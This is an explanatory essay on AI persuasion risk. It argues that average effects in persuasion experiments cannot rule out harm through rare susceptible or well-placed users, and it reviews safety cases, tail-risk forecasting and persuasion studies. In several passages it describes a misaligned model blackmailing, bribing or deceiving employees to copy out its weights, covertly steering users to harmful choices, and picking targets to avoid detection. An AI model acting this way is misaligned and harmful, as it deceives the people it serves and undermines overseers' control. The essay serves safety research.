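# Rare susceptible and well-placed users as a route for AI influence in large deployments

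## The argument that an AI could not talk people into causing serious harm

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT now talk with more than a billion people a week. AI safety researchers worry that a model could cause serious harm through the people it talks to. A common-sense reply is that the models are not persuasive enough, since a conversation with a chatbot may shift someone's opinion a little, but getting a person to sabotage a power station takes far more. This reply is reasonable for the typical user, but a model with a billion users may only have to persuade a few who are unusually susceptible and well placed to cause harm.

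### Safety cases and inability arguments

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk in a given setting is acceptable. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) sets out how an AI company might write one about its models' influence on people. The paper considers internal deployment, in which a developer's own staff and contractors use a model, often before the public can. It focuses on misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. A model could pick up such aims in training and keep them, either because training did not happen to select against them or because the model learned to hide them.

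A safety case breaks one broad claim into smaller ones. In Dassanayake and colleagues' example, the broad claim is that the model will not copy its own weights out of the company. (The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who holds them can run the model outside the developer's control.) The developer attaches a limit to the claim, such as a chance of no more than one in a million per year. The developer then has to show both that the model will not get its weights out through a cyberattack and that it will not get them out by manipulating an employee.

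There are three ways to support a branch like this. One is to argue that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried (an inability argument). Another is to argue that monitoring and other safeguards would stop the model even if it is capable of causing the harm (a control argument). The third is to argue that the model would not try (a trustworthiness argument).

An inability argument works whatever the model's aims are, because if a model cannot talk people into causing serious harm, nobody has to find out whether it is disposed to. Evaluators can test this directly by giving the model the task, making sure it is doing its best, and checking that it still fails. Testing influence over people this way requires human participants, which most other tests of dangerous capabilities do not. Evaluators can also provide indirect evidence by showing that the model lacks a skill the task requires,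 such as planning over many steps or working out what another person believes. Dassanayake and colleagues rate indirect evidence as weaker because it assumes that the list of required skills is complete. In mid-2025 they thought that inability arguments would be enough for the models of the time, and they expected developers to need the other two kinds of argument as models improved.

Persuasion has its own branch because people can do things that a model cannot. A model that cannot break into a computer may be talking to someone who has the password, and if it cannot mix chemicals or sign a contract, it may find a user who can. Dassanayake and colleagues describe several ways this might happen inside an AI company. The model might find something compromising about an engineer and blackmail him. It might promise an ambitious employee a large reward, and they remark that a small fraction of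 such people might accept. Or it might convince an employee that it is a being with moral rights which the company is violating, so that the employee campaigns for its release in good faith. None of these requires the model to have technical skill beyond conversation or to win over the staff as a whole.

### Persuasion, manipulation, susceptibility and leverage

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), uses "persuasion" broadly to mean any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. For example, a chatbot persuades a user when it lays out the trial results for a flu vaccine and the user then books an appointment. This is rational persuasion, because it works by offering facts and reasons that the user is free to examine and reject.

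Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. For example, a chatbot might falsely tell an anxious user that her bank is about to fail and that she has an hour to move her savings. The lie and the deadline both keep her from thinking it over.

Researchers define manipulation differently. Dassanayake and colleagues include bribes, threats and even sound-looking arguments when a misaligned model uses them for its own ends. Akbulut and colleagues keep coercion separate and treat rational persuasion as comparatively benign. Their narrower definition is clearer, but a safety case that only rules out manipulation in this sense would be incomplete. A disaster would be just as bad if a model caused it by giving somebody true facts and valid reasons. An argument that a model is unable to cause harm through people therefore has to cover every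 kind of persuasion, though manipulation is the most worrying kind.

Susceptibility is how easily a person is influenced, whether because of lasting traits or temporary circumstances. A man who has barely slept for four days and has nobody else to talk to may believe a story he would normally dismiss.

Leverage is the harm or change a person could bring about through money, access, expertise, authority or audience. An engineer who can shut off a city's water pumps has a lot of leverage, whether she is gullible or sceptical.

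### What an average effect describes

Evidence about how persuasive a model is comes mostly from experiments. Their main result is usually an average treatment effect, which is the difference in mean outcome between people exposed to an influence attempt and a control group. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, recruited 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India for nine experiments on public policy, finance and health. Each participant first marked a belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with a model for at least five exchanges while it covertly argued for one side. The control group turned over information cards instead. Afterwards, all participants marked the scale again and then faced choices about whether to act on their view, including one that involved money.

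The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison isolates what a conversation adds to reading slanted material. Without a control group, the researchers could not have separated the model's influence from the effect of just thinking about the topic for a few minutes.

Attitude studies usually report the result in percentage points, where one point is one unit on the 0 to 100 scale. An effect of 8 points means that the two group means differ by 8 points, not that a conversation moves each person by about 8. Very different effects on individuals can produce the same difference in means. Here are ten invented people, with the view each would hold after reading the cards and after talking to the model.

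| Person | After the cards | After the conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 6 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| 8 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 9 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 10 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Mean | 29.5 | 37.5 | 8 |

The average treatment effect is 8 points, but nobody's view shifted by that amount. Nine people did not change their views, and one went from firm disagreement to near-total agreement.

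Now imagine a second group of ten who start from the same scores and all move by exactly 8 points, so the average is the same. Suppose that a person acts on the belief only once their score passes 85. Person 7 in the first group acts, but nobody in the second group does, because the highest score there is 68. The average is enough to compare typical opinion in the two groups, but it doesn't show whether anyone might do something drastic.

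Researchers running a real experiment see less than this table shows, because no participant can both have the conversation and not have it. Each participant supplies a value for only one of the two middle columns. The researchers can compare the means of those columns, but they cannot observe the column of individual differences.

### The argument and the objection

A developer who wanted to rest an inability argument on experiments like these could put it in three steps:

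1. In experiments, conversations with AI models change people's attitudes by a moderate amount on average.
2. A moderate change of attitude does not make a person do something gravely harmful.
3. So the model could not cause grave harm through people, even if it tried.

This argument has considerable merit. Most people are far from wanting to poison a reservoir, and someone whose willingness rises from 2 to 10 on a 100-point scale is still very unwilling. Even someone who did want to would need nerve and competence, and would have plenty of time to reconsider or be talked out of it by a friend.

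The weak point is between the first step and the second. The first is about an average over many people, and the second is about what happens inside one person. To get from one to the other, the argument has to assume that a moderate average effect means a moderate effect on everybody, which is exactly what fails in the table. Spelled out, the objection runs:

1. An average effect can be moderate while a few people move a very long way.
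2. A widely used model talks with a large part of the whole population, so it is likely to meet some of those people if they exist.
3. Some grave harms need only one person, or a handful.
4. So a moderate average does not show that the model could not cause grave harm through people.

This argument does not show that the AI is dangerous, only that an average cannot establish that it is safe. Perhaps no one in the population would respond as Person 7 did on a serious question, or perhaps such people exist but could not do much damage. These are factual questions that an average cannot settle. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest that a developer show a very low success rate for attempted manipulation, which at least counts the individual successes that an average can hide.

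Someone might also object that newspapers and television have reached audiences of this size for decades, which must have included the same few susceptible people, and society has coped. The comparison has some force, but a broadcast is the same for everyone, while a chatbot answers each person separately. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that a model does not tire, can keep up an effort across many conversations, and can use what a person has told it to fit its approach to that person's motives. A chatbot can ask a susceptible person questions until it finds the right words, which a broadcaster could have found only by luck. That makes the worry more serious for chatbots than for television, although the comparison does not show how much more.

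The experiments also did not test whether an AI could persuade people to commit grave acts, and a larger sample would not change that. Akbulut and colleagues note that researchers cannot ethically induce real harm in their participants, so they measured small changes in belief and small commitments. Any conclusion about a catastrophe is therefore an extrapolation, whether the average effect is moderate or large.

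### How many people a deployed model meets

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. In early December, Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026) reported about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, roughly one in twelve of whom paid.

ChatGPT has grown quickly. It had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and by the end of July OpenAI had announced more than a billion active users, CTV News reported. Adam Fry, an OpenAI product lead, said the company had by then added 200 million in two months, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026).

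UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives more than 2.5 billion messages a day for mid-2025, or about 29,000 a second. Some 700 million weekly users sent them, an average of between three and four messages per user per day. User counts are more recent, and if people still write at that rate, 1.2 billion users would send over four billion messages a day, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

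Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that about a tenth of the world's adults had taken up ChatGPT by July 2025. Nearly 80% of conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing, so most use is routine. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues were large for the field, but ChatGPT has about 119,000 weekly users for every participant in them. Those participants came from crowd-working sites and used the model in a single sitting, whereas ChatGPT's users include people in every sort of job and state of mind, and many of them return day after day.

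### Why one user might matter

A single user with no special position might matter because a conversation could influence him much more than it would influence other people. Person 7 is such a user, and if he exists, the assumption that everyone responds about as much as the average is false. He could do only what an ordinary person can do, but that may still include violence against himself or others.

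A user might also matter because she is well placed, even if she is no more persuadable than her neighbours. If she is an official who is already undecided about approving something dangerous, a shift of 8 points could be enough to settle her decision. The second step of the inability argument claims that moderate changes of attitude do not lead to grave acts. That is true for most people because they are not facing a grave decision, but it is much less safe to assume about somebody whose job consists of making such decisions, some of which are close.

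The worst case is a user who is both susceptible and well-placed, and how often that happens is hard to guess without data. An air traffic controller in a severe mental crisis will probably lose access to the control room before long, but a company founder in the same condition may have nobody above him who could limit his authority.

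## How small rates of success turn into many people

If a model tries to talk N people into something and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of successes is Np. If it approaches 5,000 people and p is one in 1,000, the expected number is five.

Some harms need only one success, so the chance of at least one matters too. If each of N attempts succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, then they all fail with probability (1 − p)^N and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a million attempts and a success rate of one in a million, the expected number of successes is one, but the chance of at least one is only about 63%, because a million attempts will sometimes produce more than one success and sometimes none.

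In the middle columns of this table, a model tries once to influence each of the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported. In the last two columns, it tries in only one conversation in 10,000, which makes 120,000 attempts if each user has one conversation.

| Success rate | Expected successes, everyone approached | Chance of at least one | Expected successes, 1 in 10,000 approached | Chance of at least one |
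|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,200,000 | almost 100% | 120 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,200 | almost 100% | 0.12 | 11% |
| 1 in 100 million | 12 | 99.999% | 0.0012 | 0.12% |

Trying less often greatly reduces the chance of any success if the success rate is already very low, but these figures cover a single round of conversations. If every user has one conversation a week and the model tries to influence the user in one in 10,000 conversations, it makes about 6.2 million attempts in a year. The chance of at least one success is then 99.8% if one attempt in a million succeeds, and about 6% if one in 100 million does.

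The arithmetic doesn't determine p, the chance of success with each user. One in 1,000 may be far too low an estimate for getting someone to try a new toothpaste, and one in 100 million may be far too high for getting someone to poison a reservoir. But a request that would almost never work on any one user could still succeed with someone in a large deployment. If a model approached all 1.2 billion users, p would have to be below about one in 120 billion to keep the chance of even one success under 1%.

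### Three populations with the same average

Using a single p for everyone ignores the differences between people. An invented susceptibility score for each of the 1.2 billion users can show how much those differences matter. The average score is 10, and a conversation can push a person into doing something drastic only if their score is above 100. How many users score above 100?

If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean) of 10, then a score of 100 is nine standard deviations above the mean.

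If the scores instead follow a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed shape that economists often use for large fortunes, the fraction of people above a score x is (5.86/x)^2.41. The mean and standard deviation are again both 10.

Finally, suppose that almost everyone's scores follow the bell curve, but one person in a million belongs to a separate group with scores around 150. This group raises the overall average by only 0.00014, and the standard deviation is still 10 after rounding.

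| Score | People above it, bell curve | People above it, Pareto | People above it, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.6 million | 11.6 million | 1.6 million |
| 70 | 1 | 3.0 million | 1,200 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.3 million | 1,200 |

At a score of 40, the three populations differ by at most a factor of about seven. At 100, the bell curve gives a one in seven billion chance that even one such person exists, while the Pareto distribution gives more than a million of them. This is because each further step up a bell curve removes a larger share of the remaining people than the last, whereas doubling the score on a Pareto curve always divides the number of people by the same factor, here about five.

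In the mixture, the answer is the size of the rare group, which can't be inferred from data on the other 1.2 billion people. A random sample of 10,000 people from the Pareto population would include about eleven with scores above 100, so a heavy tail of this kind might at least show up in a large study. A sample of the same size from the mixture would have a 1% chance of including even one.

Nobody knows which distribution best fits grave acts. Bell curves arise when many small influences add up, which could well explain why some people are a little more trusting than others. But a psychotic episode differs in kind from being a little more trusting, and a mixture seems the more natural way to represent it.

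### Forecasting rare failures of a model

Estimating how often a language model will misbehave is a similar problem, and researchers have made more progress on it because models are easier to test than people. The direct approach is to run many realistic conversations and count the failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes doing this by having a new model write the next response in past conversations with users. The method's forecasts of the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour were off by a median factor of 1.5, though the full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), reports one forecast that was too low by a factor of 21.

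Some failures are too rare to measure by counting. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so a behaviour at that limit would occur 12,500 times a day.

To extrapolate further, researchers use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating events more extreme than any in the data. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records. It rests on a theorem that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value in a sample approaches one of only three types as the sample grows, whatever the rest of the data look like. A forecaster can therefore ignore the ordinary cases and fit a simple curve to the most extreme ones.

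The Gumbel distribution is the simplest of the three. In a Gumbel-type tail, each equal step up in score makes cases rarer by about the same factor. If one river reading in 100 is above 20 feet and one in 1,000 is above 25, then about one in 10,000 should be above 30 and one in a million above 40.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this to queries, the inputs that users send to a model. Their method has five steps:

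1. Estimate each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. A model might refuse to explain how to make chlorine gas 995 times in 1,000 and explain it the other five, which makes the elicitation probability 0.5%. A tester who asked only once would probably see a refusal and conclude that the query was harmless.
2. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). This spreads out the small probabilities, so that 1% becomes about −1.5 and 50% becomes about 0.4.
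3. Take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest is roughly the score that one query in 1,000 exceeds, and the tenth highest is roughly the score that one in 100 exceeds. Statisticians call such cut-offs quantiles.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where ψ is a score and S is the fraction of queries that score above it.
5. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is −(log n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability.

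Suppose that one query in 100 scores above −2 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then raises the highest expected score by 0.5, so one in 100,000 should score above −0.5. At these scores, the worst query in the test produced the behaviour about 1% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 should produce it about 19% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast the chance that at least one of many queries would produce a specific harmful output, using the at-least-one formula with a different p for each query.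 This chance could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed.

A simpler alternative to the Gumbel method fitted a bell curve to all the scores, using their mean and standard deviation, and estimated the extremes from that curve. It underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Extrapolating from typical cases therefore usually made the model look safer than it was, even when the data were plentiful and the aim was to predict the model's behaviour.

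The Gumbel method can underestimate risk. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used it on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. They show that forecasts tend to be too low if the true tail is heavier than the straight line implies, and can be badly too low if the test is missing a rare kind of input. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were unusually strong attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

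This is the mixture problem again. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can predict the rare scores. They retrain the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the forecast line, which cut the squared forecast error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60. This fix doesn't work for differences among users, because developers can't retrain people.

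Other work tries to measure each query's risk with less computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked 10,000 times. To avoid sampling so many answers, the researchers built a deliberately unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activity. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

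Wording also had a large effect. A separate model rephrased each request 25 times without trying to trick anyone. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective rephrasing raised the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, another small model, from about one in a million to 19%. If people are even slightly like this, someone who is unmoved by one version of an argument may still be persuaded by another.

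Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one response in ten reaches the first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, the chance of reaching the sixth is one in a million, although no single step is hard to measure. They caution that their probabilities apply to their artificial set of prompts and are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a related method to save effort, sampling more from half-written responses that look likely to end badly.

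### When the random element is a person

For a model to cause harm through someone, the model has to make the attempt and the person has to go along with it. The forecasting methods above estimate how often a model does something, so they could help estimate how often it makes such an attempt, provided that testers can recognise one. Estimating how often people go along with an attempt is harder.

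A tester can measure how often a model gives a rare response by putting the same query to it 10,000 times, since the model starts afresh each time. Researchers can't test one person this way, because people remember earlier conversations. If a man doesn't hand over his password, a researcher can't tell whether he had a 3% chance of doing so or none. Pooling him with similar people gives a rate for the group, but it doesn't show which members are unusually susceptible.

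Importance sampling also has no obvious human version. It needs the exact probability of each response under the original and the altered model, which researchers can compute for a language model but not for a person. They would also have to make participants more suggestible than they are, which ethics boards are unlikely to approve.

Researchers must also decide what to score. An elicitation probability is the chance of the behaviour that worries the tester. The nearest equivalent in a persuasion experiment is a shift in attitude or a small donation. Extending a straight line through the largest of these is informative only if a grave act lies further along the same line. Breaking the path to a grave act into stages, as Eshra and colleagues do, might help a little. A person has to believe the model, then take a small step, then a larger one. But experimenters could measure only the early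 stages.

Conversations add a further complication because each reply depends on the one before. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to longer exchanges with a simulated user. That seems reasonable for typical users, but the simulator would be least reliable for the rare people who matter here, because it would have learned from very few of them.

A model can receive new queries indefinitely, but once it has spoken with all 1.2 billion users, further conversations are with the same people. If susceptibility were a fixed trait, N would be close to the number of users, however many conversations they had. But susceptibility also depends on circumstances. A woman who was unmoved in March might respond differently in November, after losing her job. The right N is therefore probably between the number of users and the number of conversations.

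Even if someone solved all of this, the extrapolation would be long. Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, but going from the roughly 10,000 participants in the Google DeepMind experiments to ChatGPT's user base would mean extrapolating across five.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The formula for at least one success assumes that attempts are independent, but copies of one model share the same skills and make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model's approach works on one person in a million and a 90% chance that it works on nobody. The average success rate is one in ten million, so the expected number of successes among 1.2 billion people is 120. With that average, the formula makes at least one success look practically certain, when the real chance is 10%. The expected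 number is still correct, but the actual number will be either about 1,200 or zero.

Each attempt also risks detection. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and leads the developer to shut the model down with probability d, the chance of a success before the shutdown is about p/(p + d), regardless of the number of users. With p at one in a million and d at one in 1,000, that chance is about 0.1%. The number of users does matter if the developer is slow to act. At 120,000 attempts a week, a developer who takes a week to act on a report gives the model a further 11% chance of success. A model that chose its targets well would also be harder to catch.

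The number of people a harm requires matters just as much. Swinging a national election usually takes many thousands of votes, so 1,200 unusually persuadable people scattered around the world would hardly affect it. For that kind of harm, the average effect is the right measure, and even a moderate average may be worrying. At the other extreme, some acts require two particular people to authorise them together. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of giving in, and they decide independently, the chance that both do is one in a trillion. That chance is much higher if one of them can persuade the other.

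For a harm that one person can commit alone, N is the number of users able to commit it. That number is close to the full 1.2 billion only for harms that almost anyone could commit, such as attacking a stranger. If only 10,000 users are in a position to shut down part of a power grid, a success rate of one in a million gives an expected 0.01 successes and about a 1% chance of at least one.

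## What persuasion experiments measure and how much people differ in them

Researchers can estimate how readily people go along with a model by telling the model to persuade them and measuring what changes. Since 2024 they have done this with more than 100,000 people, nearly all adults who had agreed to take part in a study. A short conversation can clearly change opinions and prompt small actions, but it is harder to establish whether some people change far more than others.

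### Changing opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, in which 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, in which the model argued for one side. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes.

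These conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. People who began by disagreeing moved by 15.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training they had tried would raise the average effect to 15.9 points, and to 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing.

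The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Instructions to concentrate on evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The inaccuracies don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use made-up information.

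The later stages of training affected persuasiveness more than a model's size did. A model trained with ten times the computing power would be an estimated 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in those later stages were 3.5 points apart. So a developer that has tested one version of a model can't assume the next will be about as persuasive just because it is no bigger.

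*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The best human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

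| Persuader | Average effect on opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 to 14 |

The models' advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Models held to human length and pace did no better than the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why the number of claims matters so much, but they suggest that a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. If so, a model can persuade people who respond to very different arguments without knowing anything about them in advance.

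Most of the persuasive effect faded over time. In the 2025 trial, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the study comparing AI with experts, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when participants were contacted again five to ten months after the conversations, and the human effect was no longer detectable. To keep someone persuaded for a year, a model would probably have to keep talking to them. Many people talk to a chatbot every day, but whether repeated conversations sustain the effect is an open question.

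### From opinions to actions

An AI can cause harm through a user only if the user acts, so experiments that measure behaviour are more informative than those that measure only opinions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on behaviour, with 14,779 adults in the UK. A model tried to get each participant to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

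A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with a control group that chatted about a neutral topic. The first result means that at least roughly one participant in eight signed because of the conversation. An average shift on an attitude scale measures how far attitudes moved, so it doesn't give a minimum share of people who were persuaded.

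The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in their first study and eight strategies in their second. The correlations between effects on opinions and effects on signatures were 0.05 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it had the smallest effect on signatures of the eight strategies, at 16.2 points. The strategy with the largest effect, at 23.7 points, let the model choose freely from a set of techniques, which included leading people through a series of small commitments and getting them to plan when and how they would act. With only 15 and eight conditions, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. The correlations also compare conditions rather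 than individuals, so they don't show whether the people who changed their minds most were the ones who signed.

The conversations changed opinions mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, but they got extra signatures mainly from those who did. Inability arguments that rest on attitude experiments can therefore miss cases where a chatbot persuades people to act on views they already hold. Someone who already believes that a local laboratory should be burned down has little room to move on an attitude scale, so an attitude experiment would record almost no effect even if a chatbot talked him into setting the fire.

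The last part of the comparison with expert persuaders measured donations. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The model raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

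### Models with a hidden aim

A misaligned model would have reason to hide its goals. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in both of their AI groups. In one group, they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other, they told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how many of the participants who started on the opposite side from the model (or the cards) ended up on its side.

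| Subject | After one-sided cards | After a model with a covert goal | After a model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In finance, the model persuaded far more people than the cards did, whether or not it was instructed to manipulate them. In health, it persuaded more people than the cards only when instructed to manipulate. The researchers had written the health cards as reviews from ordinary users, and these were unusually persuasive, which shows how much a result can depend on what the model is compared with.

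The frequency of manipulative tactics was a poor predictor of how well the model persuaded people. The model used at least one such tactic in 30% of its replies when told to and in 9% when not, but results for the two groups were often statistically indistinguishable. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. A monitor that looks only for manipulative language could therefore miss effective persuasion.

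Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested dishonest advice on 233 people. Participants talked to GPT-4o for at least ten exchanges about choices such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to deal with criticism at work. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap tracker with a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. Some participants received neutral advice, while for the others the model had secret instructions to steer them towards one of the harmful options.

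In the financial scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the manipulative adviser and 28% with the neutral one (the paper's abstract gives 36% for the neutral adviser). In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42% and 13%. Giving the model a list of established psychological tactics barely changed these rates. More than three-quarters of participants with a manipulative adviser described it as helpful, although some said they had noticed signs of an ulterior motive.

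These effects are large, but the participants were choosing among fictional, unbranded products for an imaginary user. They had little to rely on besides the adviser and nothing of their own to lose.

### How much people differ

Some evidence from political science suggests that people respond to persuasion in similar ways. Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that when people from different groups receive the same information, their opinions move in the same direction and by similar amounts. In 2020, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck reported on 59 randomised experiments with political advertisements and found small effects regardless of the message, sender or audience.

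A result from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 AI trial fits this picture. Giving some models personal information about the participant, such as age, party and the participant's own explanation of their view, added only 0.43 points to the average effect. Tailoring would probably have helped more if people needed very different arguments, assuming this is the kind of information a persuader needs.

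Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was significantly more persuasive than human experts in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. This result compares two kinds of persuader and doesn't show whether AI moves all subgroups by similar amounts. AI could move one subgroup by 20 points and another by 10, and still beat the humans by five points in both.

Evidence also suggests that people differ in how much they are persuaded. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), models argued for rival candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. On a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates, people who talked to a model backing one candidate and people who talked to a model backing the other ended up about 3 points apart in the United States and about 10 points apart in Canada and Poland. On a Massachusetts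 ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, conversations moved strong opponents by about 15 points and strong supporters by about 6, but those groups were small and the margins of error overlap.

In their supplement, Lin and colleagues searched for the kinds of people who respond most, using a machine-learning method called a causal forest. It works roughly like this:

1. An algorithm splits the participants into two groups by some characteristic, such as age, choosing a split that makes the effect of the conversation differ as much as possible between the groups.
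2. It splits those groups again by other characteristics, and so on, producing a decision tree.
3. It builds many such trees from different parts of the data and combines them to estimate the effect for people with any given set of characteristics.
4. The researchers check the estimates on participants whom the algorithm has not yet seen.

In Canada, the most important characteristic was trust in AI, and people who trusted it more were persuaded more. In Poland, it was age, and older people were persuaded less. The researchers did this analysis after the fact, and the most important characteristic differed between the two countries, so these patterns need further testing.

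Akbulut and colleagues also found that results in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Participants in India were more willing to commit money to a policy campaign or a health product, even though fewer of them strengthened their existing beliefs.

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) ran a longer study, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. They had 770 Italian adults talk with a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety over mathematics. Participants tended to keep their original convictions, but they differed a great deal in how far they said the conversations had changed their views. The title overstates the evidence, because participants judged their own change and all of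 them talked to a model, so there was no untreated comparison group.

Groups in a trial can have the same average response even when the individuals within them respond very differently. Suppose that one participant in 50 was recently bereaved, and that a certain conversation moves those people by 60 points and everyone else by 8. The overall average is about 9 points. Recent bereavement is presumably about as common among left-wing voters as among right-wing ones, and in the north as in the south, so each of these groups would also average about 9. A researcher who compared these groups without asking about bereavement would report that everybody responds alike, and would miss the people who move more than seven times as far as the rest.

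A causal forest has the same limitation, because it can split people only by characteristics the survey measured. The Canadian survey covered 19, including income, belief in God and interest in politics, but not grief, debt, sleeplessness or delusions. The published plots also vary one characteristic at a time while holding the others at their median, so they describe people who are typical in every other respect.

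If the people who respond most strongly were mainly young, poor, or on one side in politics, comparisons between groups would show some of the difference. The group averages are similar, so large differences of that kind look unlikely for political messages. But susceptibility that is rare, or that comes from something no survey asked about, would barely change the averages.

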